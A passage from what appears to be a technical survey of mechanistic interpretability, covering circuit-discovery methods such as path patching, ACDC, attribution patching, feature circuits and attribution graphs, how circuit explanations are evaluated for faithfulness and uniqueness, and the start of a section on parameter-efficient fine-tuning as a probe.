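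Wang and colleagues found these heads by working backwards from the output with a technique they call path patching. Ordinary activation patching replaces a head's output for all later components, whereas path patching replaces it only along chosen paths. In this work, those paths lead to one receiver, such as the logits or another head's query, without passing through other attention heads. Everything after the receiver then runs as usual. This separates a head's effect on one receiver from its effects on the rest of the model. According to the survey *Unboxing the Black Box* (2025), later work generalised the technique to any number of paths.

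The researchers began with the logits as the receiver. Patching L9H9, L9H6 or L10H0 sharply lowered the logit difference, while patching L10H7 or L11H10 raised it. The first three heads attend strongly to "Mary", with an average weight of 0.59. To check that these heads copy names in general, they took the residual stream at a name, multiplied it by a head's value and output matrices, and converted the result into logits. The name was among the top five tokens more than 95% of the time, compared with less than 20% for an average head. L10H7 and L11H10 instead lower the logit of the name they attend to.

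Next, they asked why the name movers attend to "Mary" rather than "John", and made the name movers' queries the receiver. This identified the four S-inhibition heads ("S" stands for the subject, John). Patching all four at once made the name movers attend more to the first "John" and less to "Mary".

The S-inhibition heads get their information from the second "John", so the researchers next used these heads' values as the receiver. They found two clear duplicate-token heads and two clear induction heads, and traced the induction heads' keys back to the previous-token heads. Normally, an induction head at the second "John" helps predict "went", the word that followed the first "John". Here, the S-inhibition heads instead use its output as a pointer to the first "John". When the researchers replaced the outputs of the duplicate-token and induction heads with outputs from sentences that changed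 the position signal, the logit difference fell at least 88% as much as when they patched the S-inhibition heads. Changing the names but keeping their positions had less than 8% of that effect.

Since the model relies on repetition, repeating "Mary" should cause errors. Wang and colleagues inserted a sentence such as "Mary had a good day", and the model then gave the wrong name a higher probability 23% of the time. When the inserted sentence was about John instead, the rate was 0.4%. This supports the general account, although someone could have thought of the same trick without knowing the circuit.

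The account also leaves out the MLP layers. Removing any one of them except the first has little effect on performance, but removing all of them makes the model unable to do the task. The 26 heads therefore account for how information about the names moves between positions, but not for everything the model computes to do the task.

### Pruning one edge at a time

Finding the indirect-object circuit took a lot of manual work. Conmy, Mavor-Parker and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability*, automate the search for edges with an algorithm called ACDC (Automatic Circuit DisCovery). Researchers still have to choose the prompts, the kind of node and a threshold $\tau$, and then work out what each component does.

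ACDC starts with the full graph $G$ and prunes it to a subgraph $H$:

1. Go through the nodes from the output back to the input.
2. For each edge that enters the current node, replace its value with the one from the corrupted run. Call the resulting graph $H_{\text{new}}$.
3. Remove the edge permanently if

$$D_{\text{KL}}(G\,\|\,H_{\text{new}})-D_{\text{KL}}(G\,\|\,H)<\tau ,$$

and restore it otherwise.

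$D_{\text{KL}}$ is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the full model's next-token probabilities and the subgraph's. An edge is therefore kept only if removing it makes the predictions noticeably worse, given the edges already removed.

One test task uses prompts like "The war lasted from 1517 to 15", which GPT-2 small continues with a two-digit number above 17. ACDC kept 68 of about 32,000 edges, and earlier researchers had found all 68 by hand. In other cases, the result depended heavily on the corrupted inputs. For two small programs compiled into transformers, ACDC did badly when it replaced activations with those from corrupted inputs, but it recovered the circuits perfectly when it replaced them with zeros.

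The circuit ACDC finds can also depend on the order in which it tests the edges. Suppose two edges carry the same signal and either is enough, as in an OR gate. Removing the first one tested changes nothing, so ACDC discards it. The other is then necessary, so ACDC keeps it. The resulting circuit works but contains only one of the two routes, and testing the edges in the opposite order would have given the other one.

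ACDC needs about one forward pass per edge for every pair of prompts. It tests each edge only once, so the number of passes grows roughly with the square of the number of nodes. *Attribution Patching Outperforms Automated Circuit Discovery* (Syed, Rager and Conmy, 2023) describes this growth as exponential. Even quadratic growth requires too much computation for small nodes in large models. On a prompt of 1,024 tokens, Chinchilla, a 70-billion-parameter model, has 2.7 billion neuron activations to patch, even without considering edges.

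### Estimating effects with gradients

Attribution patching estimates the effects of all these replacements at once. If an activation is $a$ in the clean run and $a'$ in the corrupted run, and $m$ is the metric, such as the logit difference, the estimated effect of replacing $a$ with $a'$ is

$$\hat\Delta=(a'-a)\cdot\frac{\partial m}{\partial a}.$$

Attribution patching estimates a component's effect by multiplying the change in its activation between the clean and corrupted runs by the gradient. This is like gradient times input in salience maps, but with the corrupted run as the baseline. Two forward passes provide the activations, and one backward pass provides the gradients for every component.

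Syed and colleagues extended the method to edges. Corrupting the edge from $u$ to $v$ changes the input of $v$ by $z'_u-z_u$, so they multiply this change by the gradient with respect to the input of $v$:

$$\text{score}(u\to v)=(z'_u-z_u)\cdot\nabla_v m .$$

They then keep the edges with the largest absolute scores. On two of three tasks, the resulting circuits matched those found by hand better than ACDC's did. The method apparently picks out many of the right edges even though its scores are poor estimates of the real patching effects. On a task about Python documentation, the scores explained only 27% of the variance in those effects and tended to be about twice as large. Syed and colleagues recommend using the scores to discard most edges and then running ACDC on the rest.

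### Where the gradient estimate fails

Like gradient times input, attribution patching can miss a component when the model's output is flat around the clean activation but changes further away. Kramár, Lieberum and colleagues (2024), in *AtP*, found that this often happens with attention. Suppose an attention weight is $1/(1+e^{-s})$, and the score $s$ falls from 6 in the clean run to −2 in the corrupted one. The weight falls from 0.998 to 0.119, but the slope at 6 is so small that the gradient predicts a drop of only 0.02. To fix this, they recompute the attention weights exactly and use the gradient only for the rest of the model.

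They also found that some important components had estimates close to zero because their direct and indirect effects nearly cancelled. For example, if a component's direct effect is 1.00 and its indirect effect is −0.90, the total is 0.10. Overestimating the size of the indirect effect by 10% gives −0.99 and shrinks the estimated total to 0.01. To disrupt such cancellations, they repeat the backward pass once per layer, each time blocking the gradient through that layer, and average the absolute scores.

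Zhang and Wang (2026), in *When Attribution Patching Lies*, argue that most of the error comes from how the rest of the network responds to the change, and not from the nonlinear function at the patched component. They add the next term of the approximation:

$$\Delta\approx\delta\cdot\nabla m+\tfrac12\,\delta^\top H\,\delta ,$$

where $\delta=a'-a$ and $H$ is the matrix of second derivatives of $m$ with respect to the activation. The size of the second term divided by the size of the first serves as a reliability score. If it is close to 1, the estimate may be badly wrong or even have the wrong sign. Researchers can then compute the correction only for components with high scores, at the cost of one more backward pass each.

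Zhang and Wang found almost no correlation (0.04) between this curvature of the whole network and the curvature of a neuron's own activation function. Correcting the estimates with the activation function's curvature made them worse. For large changes, they divided the path from $a$ to $a'$ into steps and corrected each one. With five steps, this reduced the error in Llama 3.1 8B by up to 82%.

### Averaging gradients between two prompts

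Edge attribution patching with integrated gradients, which Hanna and colleagues introduced, replaces the single gradient with an average. The model runs on $m$ blends of the two prompts' embeddings, and the score is

$$\text{score}(u\to v)=(z'_u-z_u)\cdot\frac1m\sum_{k=1}^{m}\nabla_v L\Big(x'+\frac{k}{m}(x-x')\Big),$$

where $x$ and $x'$ are the clean and corrupted embeddings and $L$ is a loss, such as the negative of the logit difference. Five steps are usually enough.

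Averaging the gradients over the blended prompts also makes it possible to use the Kullback–Leibler divergence from the unpatched model as the loss. This divergence is at its minimum of zero on the clean prompt, so its gradient there is zero for every edge, but the gradient is nonzero on the blended prompts.

When Hanna and colleagues tested subject-verb agreement, the single-gradient method found no working circuit until they allowed it 1,000 edges. It ranked the essential edge from the embeddings to the first MLP layer too low, while the averaged version ranked it highly. Many of the heads the single-gradient method selected also received no input from the circuit. But on the indirect-object task, when both methods scored edges by logit difference, their circuits recovered only about 60% of the model's performance, while circuits based on real patching quickly passed 80%.

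These are approximate costs for one pair of prompts in GPT-2 small:

| Method | Forward passes | Backward passes |
|---|---|---|
| ACDC, or patching every edge | 32,500 | 0 |
| Attribution patching, for nodes or edges | 2 | 1 |
| Attribution patching for nodes, with both corrections by Kramár and colleagues | Up to 4 | 13 |
| Edge attribution with integrated gradients, 5 steps | 6 | 5 |

The methods that need less compute score each edge as if it were the only one changed. ACDC tests each edge with the earlier removals in place, so it can detect when an edge has become important because its alternative was removed.

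### Circuits made of learned features

A circuit of heads and MLP layers can be hard to interpret because each component may do many things. In *Sparse Feature Circuits*, Marks, Rager and colleagues (2024) instead use sparse autoencoder features as nodes. They trained the autoencoders on the attention outputs, MLP outputs and residual stream of Pythia-70M, a small language model. The part of each activation that an autoencoder fails to reconstruct, its error term, is also a node, so the graph still contains everything the model computed.

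The researchers estimate the effect of each node with integrated gradients, keep the nodes whose estimated effect exceeds a threshold, and do the same for edges. One of their circuits handles verb agreement after phrases like "The athlete that the managers like", where the correct continuation is "does" rather than "do". Some features detect whether the main subject is singular or plural and directly promote matching verb forms. Others detect the start of the relative clause and help move information about the subject to the end of the clause. This version of the circuit has 86 nodes, few enough to label by hand, but it recovers only 21% of the model's performance.

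Feature circuits can be useful even if they explain a model's behavior incompletely. Marks and colleagues trained a classifier to tell professors from nurses on data in which gender perfectly predicted profession. On balanced data, the classifier identified the profession only 61.9% of the time, because it had mostly learned to detect gender. A person then looked through the features in its circuit and removed those that seemed irrelevant to profession. Accuracy rose to 88.5% without any new training data.

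### Attribution graphs

Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025), in *Circuit Tracing*, built graphs that describe how a model processes a single prompt. Instead of sparse autoencoders, they use a cross-layer transcoder. A transcoder learns to reproduce an MLP layer's output from its input. Its features can therefore take the place of the MLP's neurons. In the cross-layer version, a feature reads the residual stream at one layer and contributes to the MLP outputs of that layer and all later ones:

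$$a^\ell=\text{JumpReLU}(W_{\text{enc}}^\ell x^\ell),\qquad \hat y^\ell=\sum_{k\le\ell}W_{\text{dec}}^{k\to\ell}a^k .$$

Here $x^\ell$ is the residual stream at layer $\ell$, $a^\ell$ are the feature activations, and $\hat y^\ell$ is the reconstructed MLP output. JumpReLU sets activations below a threshold to zero. Training rewards accurate reconstructions with few active features.

Replacing all the MLP layers with these features gives a replacement model. For an 18-layer language model, the best replacement model predicted the same next token as the original on 50% of test prompts. The test used only prompts for which the original predicted the next token correctly but with less than 80% confidence, so they were harder than average.

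To describe one prompt more accurately, Ameisen and colleagues add an error term at each layer and position, equal to the difference between the real MLP output and its reconstruction. They also freeze every attention weight and normalisation divisor at its value in the original run. The resulting local replacement model reproduces the original's activations and logits exactly. The error terms guarantee this match, so it isn't evidence that the two models compute the answer in the same way. The researchers therefore also change features and check whether the original model responds as the graph predicts. They report that it usually does, with some deviations.

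With attention frozen, one feature's direct influence on another is linear. The edge from $s$ to $t$ has the weight

$$A_{s\to t}=a_s\,w_{s\to t},$$

where $a_s$ is the activation of $s$ and $w_{s\to t}$ adds up all the linear paths between them. The edges that enter a feature add up to its input before JumpReLU. The token embeddings and error terms also have outgoing edges, but nothing in the graph explains the error terms.

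Even a short prompt can produce a graph with millions of edges. Pruning typically removes nine tenths of the nodes and reduces the behaviour that the graph explains by a fifth. That still leaves hundreds of nodes and tens of thousands of edges, so people group similar features by hand.

In one example, the prompt is "The National Digital Analytics Group (N", and the model completes the acronym with "DAG". The graph has three main paths, which start at "Digital", "Analytics" and "Group". On each path, features for the word activate features that promote its first letter at the right place in the acronym, and these activate features that promote "DAG". Other features represent being inside an acronym that already starts with N. The word "National" has almost no influence in the graph. Ameisen and colleagues suspect that it mainly affects where the heads attend, which their method does not explain.

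A graph with frozen attention misses an important part of the indirect-object circuit. The S-inhibition heads change the name movers' queries, which changes where the name movers attend. The graph could show that information from "Mary" reaches the output, but not why the name movers copied "Mary" instead of "John".

*On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025), the companion paper on Claude 3.5 Haiku, reports that the team gained satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried, so the published graphs are selected successes rather than typical results. In *Circuit-Tracer*, Hanna, Piotrowski and colleagues (2025) describe a library that lets other researchers make such graphs for open models.

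### Circuits made of neurons

Marks and colleagues reported that fewer than 100 feature nodes explained most of Pythia-70M's performance on subject-verb agreement, while about 1,500 neurons were needed to explain half. But their "neurons" included coordinates of the residual stream and of the outputs of attention and MLP layers. Those coordinates have no special role in the model's computation, so they were a weak baseline.

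Arora and colleagues instead used the MLP's neuron activations, the values just after its nonlinear function. In Llama 3.1 8B, the resulting circuits were about 100 times smaller than those built from coordinates of the MLP output. They also replaced integrated gradients with RelP, a form of relevance propagation that freezes attention weights and other nonlinear steps and needs only one backward pass. With RelP, about 200 neurons were enough to reproduce the model's subject-verb agreement almost perfectly, similar to the number of autoencoder features required. Unlike autoencoder features, neurons need no additional training and leave no reconstruction error.

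Arora and colleagues then traced how the model answers a question about the capital of the state that contains Dallas. Of 257 neurons with high scores, they picked 23 with meaningful descriptions and sorted them into six groups, including "Dallas", "Texas", "say a capital" and "say Austin". Attribution graphs had earlier shown similar groups in another model. Changing the activations of any group except "state" altered the model's top answer. Suppressing the "Texas" neurons, for example, made the model name the capital of a different state.

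Adjusting the activation of a single neuron in the "say a capital" group could switch the answer from the capital to the state, such as from "Austin" to "Texas", on most of 50 such questions. This is good evidence that the model identifies the state as an intermediate step. The diagram as a whole is less certain, because the researchers chose fewer than a tenth of the high-scoring neurons for it, partly because their descriptions were readable.

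The circuits also have many more connections than neurons. In the subject-verb experiments, Arora and colleagues started with 1,000 neurons and needed roughly 100,000 connections to recover more than 80% of the performance. They acknowledge that a reasonably complete circuit still has too many neurons for a person to interpret easily.

Circuits can also help describe neurons. Tigges and colleagues traced which earlier neurons activate a given neuron in different texts and which later ones use its output, then grouped similar cases. In Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, most neurons had a single role or a clearly dominant one.

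### One circuit in three open models

In *In-Context Learning Amplifies a Latent Symbolic Circuit*, Wessel (2026) studied how Gemma 2-2B, Llama 3.1-8B and Qwen 3-4B learn a rule from examples in the prompt. Each example is three arbitrary tokens in the pattern ABA or ABB, and the model has to complete a new one. Earlier work had found three groups of attention heads that carry out this task. Symbol abstraction heads represent each example's last token as "same as the first" or "same as the second", symbolic induction heads apply that pattern to the new case, and retrieval heads turn the result back into a token.

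Gemma completed ABA patterns correctly 17% of the time with one example and 99% of the time with ten. Yet largely the same heads mattered in both cases, and some had up to eight times as much effect with ten examples. Wessel then patched these heads' activations from ten-example prompts into one-example prompts, which raised accuracy to 88%.

Patching also worked when the prompt had no examples and contained only the first two tokens of the sequence. Replacing the outputs of 16 of Gemma's 208 heads raised accuracy on ABA from 1% to 56%. Given the same prompt, the model repeated the first token if the activations came from ABA examples and the second if they came from ABB examples. Patching only the retrieval heads gave 18% accuracy, so the other heads did more than pass along an answer that the retrieval heads already contained.

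Wessel concludes that the examples strengthen a circuit that already exists in the weights. The experiments support this for a simple copying rule, but comparing ABA with ABB can miss components that both rules need.

Other models may solve the same task differently. The small transformers that Li and Webb trained from scratch also developed symbol abstraction heads, but not the other two groups of heads. The models instead stored the two tokens of the unfinished example in separate subspaces at the last position, and a rotation that depended on the rule moved the correct token into the subspace that determines the output. Finding the first stage of a known circuit in a new model therefore does not show that the rest is there.

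## How circuit explanations are tested

A researcher who proposes a circuit claims that its components carry out a behaviour and that the rest of the model contributes little to it. The first test of this claim, though not the only one, is to run the circuit with everything else ablated.

### Faithfulness, completeness and minimality

Wang and colleagues judged their indirect-object circuit in GPT-2 small by three criteria. Let $F(C)$ be the average logit difference when they ablate every head outside the set $C$, and let $M$ be the full model. The circuit is faithful if

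$$|F(M)-F(C)|$$

is small. The full model's average was 3.56 and the circuit's was 0.46 lower, so the circuit recovered 87% of it.

A faithful circuit can still leave out much of what the model uses. If a model has two identical routes to the answer, as in an OR gate, a circuit with only one of them is perfectly faithful. To detect the omission, researchers remove the same heads from the circuit and from the full model. The circuit is complete if

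$$|F(C\setminus K)-F(M\setminus K)|$$

is small for every subset $K$ of $C$. In the example, removing the one route in the circuit leaves it empty, while the full model still answers through the other.

A circuit is minimal if it has no unnecessary heads. For every head $v$ in it, there must be a set $K$ of other heads for which

$$|F(C\setminus K)-F(C\setminus(K\cup\{v\}))|$$

is large. The set $K$ allows for redundancy. If a circuit contains both routes, removing one changes nothing until the other is gone.

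A circuit of 26 heads has about 67 million subsets, so Wang and colleagues tested only a sample. The gap between circuit and model was small for random subsets and for whole groups of heads, but it reached 3.09 when they searched for subsets that made it as large as possible. The circuit is therefore not complete in the strict sense. Every head passed the minimality test, though some changed the logit difference by only about 1% of its original value.

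A smaller circuit without the backup and negative name movers was even more faithful, with a gap of 0.1. Faithfulness alone would have favoured this circuit, but it was less complete. When whole groups of heads were removed from both the small circuit and the full model, the full model did much better.

### What a faithfulness score depends on

Many later studies use a normalised score,

$$f=\frac{m(C)-m(\varnothing)}{m(M)-m(\varnothing)},$$

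where $m$ is the logit difference and $\varnothing$ is the model with everything ablated. Suppose the logit difference is 4 for the full model, 3 for the circuit and −1 with everything ablated. Then $f=(3+1)/(4+1)=0.8$. If the fully ablated model still scored 2, the same circuit would get only $(3-2)/(4-2)=0.5$.

The score can also exceed 1, because a circuit may omit components that push towards the wrong answer. *Incremental Sentence Processing Mechanisms in Autoregressive Transformer Language Models* (2024) reports a score of 3.48 for one circuit in Pythia-70M and 0.07 for another in Gemma. As the researchers added more features, the scores approached 1 slowly but not steadily.

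The result of an ablation also depends on the values that replace the original activations. Setting the activations to zero removes all their information, including what the prompts share, such as that the next word should be a name. Replacing them with their average over many corrupted prompts keeps this shared information. Resampling, which inserts the activation from one corrupted prompt, keeps it but also brings in that prompt's own names.

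Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024), in *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*, compared seven earlier studies and found that no two used the same ablation method. They then varied the test for the indirect-object circuit. The original test replaced the outputs of whole attention heads with averages, except at the token positions where the circuit uses those heads.

| Change to the test | Effect on the circuit's score |
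|---|---|
| Ablate edges instead of whole heads | Higher, with a median well over 100% |
| Resample instead of averaging | Lower, though clearly so only for whole heads |
| Keep or ablate each head at all positions alike | Lower |
| Average over more corrupted prompts | Higher |
| Compute a percentage for each prompt, then average | Higher |

The last change can have a large effect. Suppose the model's logit difference is 4 on one prompt and 0.5 on another, while the circuit's is 3 and 1. Dividing the circuit's average by the model's gives 89%. Calculating a percentage for each prompt gives 75% and 200%, which average 137.5%. On real prompts, some percentages were in the tens of thousands. The circuit therefore matches the model on average but not on many individual prompts.

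Resampling every head outside the circuit at all positions, as Vaidyanathan and colleagues did, also makes the circuit look worse, increasing the gap from the original 0.46 to 1.44.

Miller and colleagues conclude that the choice of ablation partly defines the task. Researchers should replace activations with zeros if they want the circuit to include the decision to output a name, and with averages if they take that decision for granted.

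### Causal scrubbing

A faithfulness test checks which components matter, but not whether the researchers have described each component's role correctly. Causal scrubbing, which Chan and colleagues proposed in 2022, checks both. The researcher first states what information each component passes on. The test then replaces each component's activation with one from a prompt chosen at random from those that share this information. Components that are irrelevant under the hypothesis get activations from arbitrary prompts. If the hypothesis is right, the model should do about as well as before, so the drop in performance measures how much the hypothesis leaves out.

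Suppose the hypothesis is that the S-inhibition heads pass on only the position of the repeated name. Scrubbing would replace their outputs with ones from a prompt that has different names but the repeated name in the same position. Wang and colleagues found that these heads also carry a weaker signal about which name is repeated, so performance should fall somewhat. An ordinary faithfulness test would not reveal the mistake, because heads inside the circuit keep their normal activations.

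A head may send different information to different receivers, so causal scrubbing chooses replacements separately for each path from input to output. Even if each head counts as a single node, GPT-2 small has $26^{12}$ such paths, or about $10^{17}$, because in each of the 12 layers a path can go through one of 12 heads or skip them, and then go through the MLP or skip it. Miller and colleagues call the approach rigorous but often intractable, and leave it out of their experiments. The test also favors vague hypotheses, since a hypothesis under which nothing is irrelevant passes automatically.

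### Models with a known answer

Nobody knows the true circuit in a trained language model, so it is hard to tell when a method has found the wrong one. *Tracr* (Lindner, Kramár and colleagues, 2023) therefore builds transformers from programs written in RASP, a small language whose operations correspond to parts of a transformer. It turns an operation on a single position into an MLP layer, and an operation that combines several positions into an attention head. It then assigns each part to a layer and sets the weights.

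One program computes the fraction of tokens so far that are "x". In the compiled model, an MLP layer writes 1 at every "x" and 0 elsewhere, and an attention head in the next layer averages these numbers. The residual stream has only 14 dimensions, 12 of them for the input.

Even here, the correct circuit depends on the ablation. The attention head also reads the input directly, but only for the token positions, which are the same in every prompt. Resampling this edge therefore changes nothing, while setting it to zero removes the position information. ACDC did badly on compiled programs when it used resampling because Conmy and colleagues had defined the correct circuit as the edges needed under zero ablation. Miller and colleagues redefined the correct circuit to match resampling. ACDC and two other algorithms, which they adapted to score edges, then found the circuit perfectly for this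 program and for one that reverses a sequence.

Unlike trained models, compiled models have no layer normalisation or superposition, and in most of them the components hardly interact. A search that scores components one at a time can therefore do well on compiled models but still miss backup heads in GPT-2. InterpBench, a 2024 benchmark, uses networks trained to implement a known circuit, which are meant to resemble ordinary trained models more closely.

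### The Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark

*MIB* (Mueller, Geiger and colleagues, 2025) compares methods on the same models, prompts and corrupted prompts. The four language models range from GPT-2 small to Llama 3.1 8B, and the tasks include the indirect-object task, arithmetic and multiple-choice questions. Researchers can submit methods to a public leaderboard, which scores them on hidden test data.

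The benchmark's first track is about finding circuits. To avoid favouring a particular circuit size, it measures the normalised score $f$ for circuits $C_k$ that keep different shares $k$ of the model's edges, and approximates

$$\text{CPR}=\int_0^1 f(C_k)\,dk,\qquad \text{CMD}=\int_0^1|1-f(C_k)|\,dk .$$

The circuit performance ratio (CPR) is higher for circuits that do the task well. The circuit-model distance (CMD) is 0 if circuits of every size behave like the full model. For one other network, trained to implement a known circuit, the benchmark measures how well each method ranks the true edges above the others (AUROC).

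| Method | AUROC, known circuit | CMD, GPT-2 small | CMD, Qwen 2.5 0.5B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random scores | 0.44 | 0.75 | 0.72 |
| Patching every edge | 0.28 | 0.02 | 0.49 |
| Attribution patching, nodes | 0.30 | 0.38 | 0.33 |
| Attribution patching, edges | 0.73 | 0.03 | 0.15 |
| Same, gradients averaged over blended inputs | 0.71 | 0.03 | 0.02 |
| Same, gradients averaged over blended activations | 0.81 | 0.03 | 0.01 |

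The CMD columns are for the indirect-object task. Patching every edge measures the effects that the gradient methods only estimate, yet it did worse than random scores on the known circuit. Mueller and colleagues suggest that they used too few examples because the method is slow, and note that the effect of removing one edge may not predict the effect of removing many. Node circuits did badly partly because including a node counts as including all its outgoing edges.

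CMD is a better measure than CPR of how well a circuit explains what a model does, including its mistakes, because circuits can have a high CPR without matching the model. If circuits of every size matched the model exactly, CPR would be 1. The method that averages gradients over inputs reached 3.20 for Gemma 2 2B, so its circuits favoured the right answer far more strongly than the full model does.

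The second track tests whether a method can find where a model stores a given variable. For example, while a model adds 17 and 25, the researcher replaces the part of an activation thought to store the carried 1 with the same part from a run on 30 and 47, where nothing is carried. If the method has found the right part, the answer should change from 42 to 32. Distributed alignment search, which learns directions from such swaps, generally did best. It succeeded in 77% of swaps in Gemma, averaged across layers, when the variable was the position of the correct answer in multiple-choice questions, compared with 63% for selected coordinates of the activation and 51% for selected sparse autoencoder features. No method reliably found the carried 1. The models may not add this way, or may store the digit in a form that these methods can't find.

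*Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (Arad, Belinkov and colleagues, 2025) reports results for new methods that several teams submitted later in 2025. One team averaged the scores of four circuit-finding methods, which raised CPR for GPT-2 small to 2.43, compared with 1.85 for the strongest gradient method. Another team discarded edges whose scores changed sign between samples of the data. This gave some of the lowest distances, but for Llama on multiple-choice questions the distance was 0.45, compared with 0.09 for plain attribution patching.

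In the second track, adding nonlinear functions to distributed alignment search raised its average success at finding the variable for a city's country in Llama from 58% to 70%. Arad and colleagues warn that such a flexible method may learn the variable itself instead of finding it in the model. Control tasks revealed the same problem with probes.

### Several circuits for one behaviour

Even a perfect score may not single out one explanation. *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* tests this with networks so small that the researchers could check every candidate explanation. One network uses two hidden layers of three neurons each to compute XOR, which is true when exactly one of two inputs is true. One way to compute XOR is to check that at least one input is true and that not both are. Another is to check whether only the first input is true or only the second is.

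The researchers found several subnetworks that compute XOR perfectly by themselves, and several consistent interpretations of the same subnetwork. They also found two different algorithms that passed every swap test, each in more than one place in the network. However, XOR has only four possible inputs, so it rules out few explanations. A task with more varied inputs could rule out more.

Chen, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *All Circuits Lead to Rome*, found multiple circuits in GPT-2 for the same task. They looked for subgraphs, which they call sheaves, that still work when every other edge is set to zero. Their search adjusts a score for each edge by gradient descent, and after finding one sheaf it penalises reusing its edges. On the indirect-object task, they found two sheaves, with 1,158 and 1,289 edges, that both ranked the correct name higher every time. The two shared only 96 edges,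 or 4.1% of the distinct edges across both. Chen and colleagues call this overlap close to chance, although two random sets of these sizes would share about 46 edges.

Chen and colleagues then ran the search 20 times. The sheaves averaged 929 edges and 99.6% accuracy, but only 11 edges appeared in all of them. They conclude that the model has many mechanisms for the task, all active in normal operation, and that none of them is the single circuit for it.

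The low overlap makes the sheaves look more different than they are. The 11 shared edges alone reach more than 90% accuracy, so most of the other edges in each sheaf add only the last few percentage points. Three of the 11 are enough for 86.7%, and without these three the search found no good sheaf for the full task. The search did find good sheaves without them when all prompts had the names in the same order, but the correct name is then always in the same place, so a circuit can succeed by copying from there.

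The three edges also suggest that a sheaf may not work the way the model does. They lead from the input through the first MLP layer to the values of L10H7, and from there to the output. In the full model, this head is a negative name mover, so it makes the correct answer less likely. In the sheaf, its queries and keys receive no input, so it presumably attends equally to every position. It would then lower the score of "John", which occurs twice, more than that of "Mary". This solves the task, but the full model does not seem to use the same method.

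Other search methods gave more consistent results. When Chen and colleagues ran ACDC with resampling and changed the order in which it tests the heads within a layer, the circuits had 353 edges on average, 174 of which were in every circuit. When circuits found by edge pruning had to match the model's probabilities for all possible next tokens, any two overlapped by at least 34%. When they only had to get the name right, the overlap fell as low as 6.4%. Much of the non-uniqueness therefore comes from requiring circuits to reproduce very little of the model's behaviour.

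Researchers can also disagree about how the same small network works. In *Evaluating Explanations*, Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025) cite two published accounts of one model that both seemed valid but contradict each other. They suggest judging explanations partly by how simple they are, whether they predict results that were unknown when they were proposed, and how hard they are to adjust to fit contrary evidence.

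### Patching two heads together

Most circuit searches measure the effect of one component at a time and assume that this effect stays the same when other components change. *What Can Activation Patching Actually Establish?* (Kadu, Kalyanasundaram and Krishnan, 2026) works out what such measurements can miss.

Suppose head A feeds head B, and a single number describes the output of each, $a$ and $b$. In the simplest case the connection is affine, so changing A moves B to $b=ma+c$. Patching only A therefore gives points on this line, while patching only B gives points where $a$ has its clean value $a_0$. Now consider

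$$g(a,b)=(a-a_0)(b-ma-c).$$

The function $g$ is zero on both lines, so if $f(a,b)$ correctly predicts the model's output in every experiment that patches one head, $f+g$ does too. Their predictions differ only when the researcher sets both heads independently.

A cubic polynomial in two variables has 10 coefficients. On each line it reduces to a cubic in one variable with 4 coefficients, and the lines share a point, so single patches fix $4+4-1=7$ quantities and leave 3, or 30%, undetermined. With five heads, there are 56 coefficients and single patches fix only 16, which leaves 71.4% undetermined. Connections that involve softmax don't have this gap, because the only polynomial that is zero everywhere single patches reach is the zero polynomial.

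Trained models are less regular. Kadu and colleagues examined 185 runs with pairs of attention layers in GPT-2 small and two Qwen models. Single patches could in principle distinguish all cubic hypotheses, but they often gave weak evidence. In 171 of the runs, patching both layers made the mean square of $g$ more than ten times as large.

They then tested directly whether a head's effect in the indirect-object circuit stays the same when another head's output changes. They changed an S-inhibition head's output and compared a name mover's effect before and after. They measured this effect by switching the name mover's output between its clean value and a replacement, so the name mover could not respond to the S-inhibition head. In the median run, the root-mean-square change over 256 combinations was 2.62% of the effect's typical size. The largest change within a run was typically 17.4%.

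A preregistered replication with 24 new prompts met both criteria for a small change in all eight sentence templates. The plan also called for a comparison with early heads that have no known role in the task, but most of those heads' effects were too close to the computer's rounding error to measure. Because this left the comparison unresolved, Kadu and colleagues call the result exploratory.

This small change and the large interactions that Vaidyanathan and colleagues found for name movers in the same circuit come from different measurements. Vaidyanathan and colleagues switch the whole rest of the model between the two prompts, while Kadu and colleagues change one S-inhibition head and fix what the name mover writes. Fixing that output excludes the S-inhibition heads' main known effect, which is on the name movers' attention. Kadu and colleagues' result therefore supports adding the two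 heads' effects only when the researcher sets both outputs.

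## Parameter-efficient fine-tuning as a probe

Circuit analysis studies a model's weights as they are. Researchers can also train a small change to the model and see how large the change must be to produce a new behaviour. They do this with parameter-efficient fine-tuning (PEFT), which trains relatively few parameters, often newly added ones, while the original weights stay frozen. The trained parameters are called an adapter. Engineers developed PEFT to save memory, and researchers later began using it as a probe.

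The reasoning is that a tiny change has little room for new knowledge or procedures. If it enables a model to solve hard maths problems, the model probably already had most of what it needed.

This inference is weaker than it looks because the adapter may be large enough to learn the task by itself, just as an MLP probe can memorise random tags. Even if the ability was already in the model, the unchanged model may never use it, so a successful adapter is evidence only that the ability was available.

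### A low-rank update

The most common method is LoRA (low-rank adaptation), which Hu and colleagues introduced in 2021. For a frozen weight matrix $W$ and an input $x$, the adapted layer computes

$$W'x=(W+BA)\,x=Wx+B(Ax).$$

If $W$ is a $d_{\text{out}} \times d_{\text{in}}$ matrix, then $A$ is $r \times d_{\text{in}}$ and $B$ is $d_{\text{out}} \times r$, where the rank $r$ is usually small. $A$ reduces the input to $r$ numbers, and $B$ turns these into a change in the output. Training adjusts the $r(d_{\text{in}}+d_{\text{out}})$ entries of $A$ and $B$.

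A rank-1 adapter for a 5,120 by 5,120 matrix has 10,240 trainable parameters, about 0.04% of the matrix's 26,214,400. $A$ is a single row $a$, $B$ is a single column $b$, and the adapter adds $(a\cdot x)\,b$ to the output for input $x$. This resembles steering with a fixed vector $b$, except that the strength depends on how well the input matches $a$.

### Prompts, masks and edits to activations

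Other PEFT methods restrict training in different ways, so their success supports different conclusions.

| Method | What training can change | What success suggests |
|---|---|---|
| Trained prompt | Vectors placed before the text | The unchanged model can do the task in some context |
| Mask | Which existing weights or neurons stay on | Part of the network already computes the property |
| ReFT, LoFiT | Activations at chosen places | Later layers can use a change made there |
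| LoRA | Weight matrices, by a low-rank update | A few added directions per matrix are enough |

A trained prompt is a short sequence of vectors that the model processes like tokens. Gradient descent optimizes these vectors. They usually don't correspond to any real words, so a user may be unable to get the same behaviour by typing a prompt.

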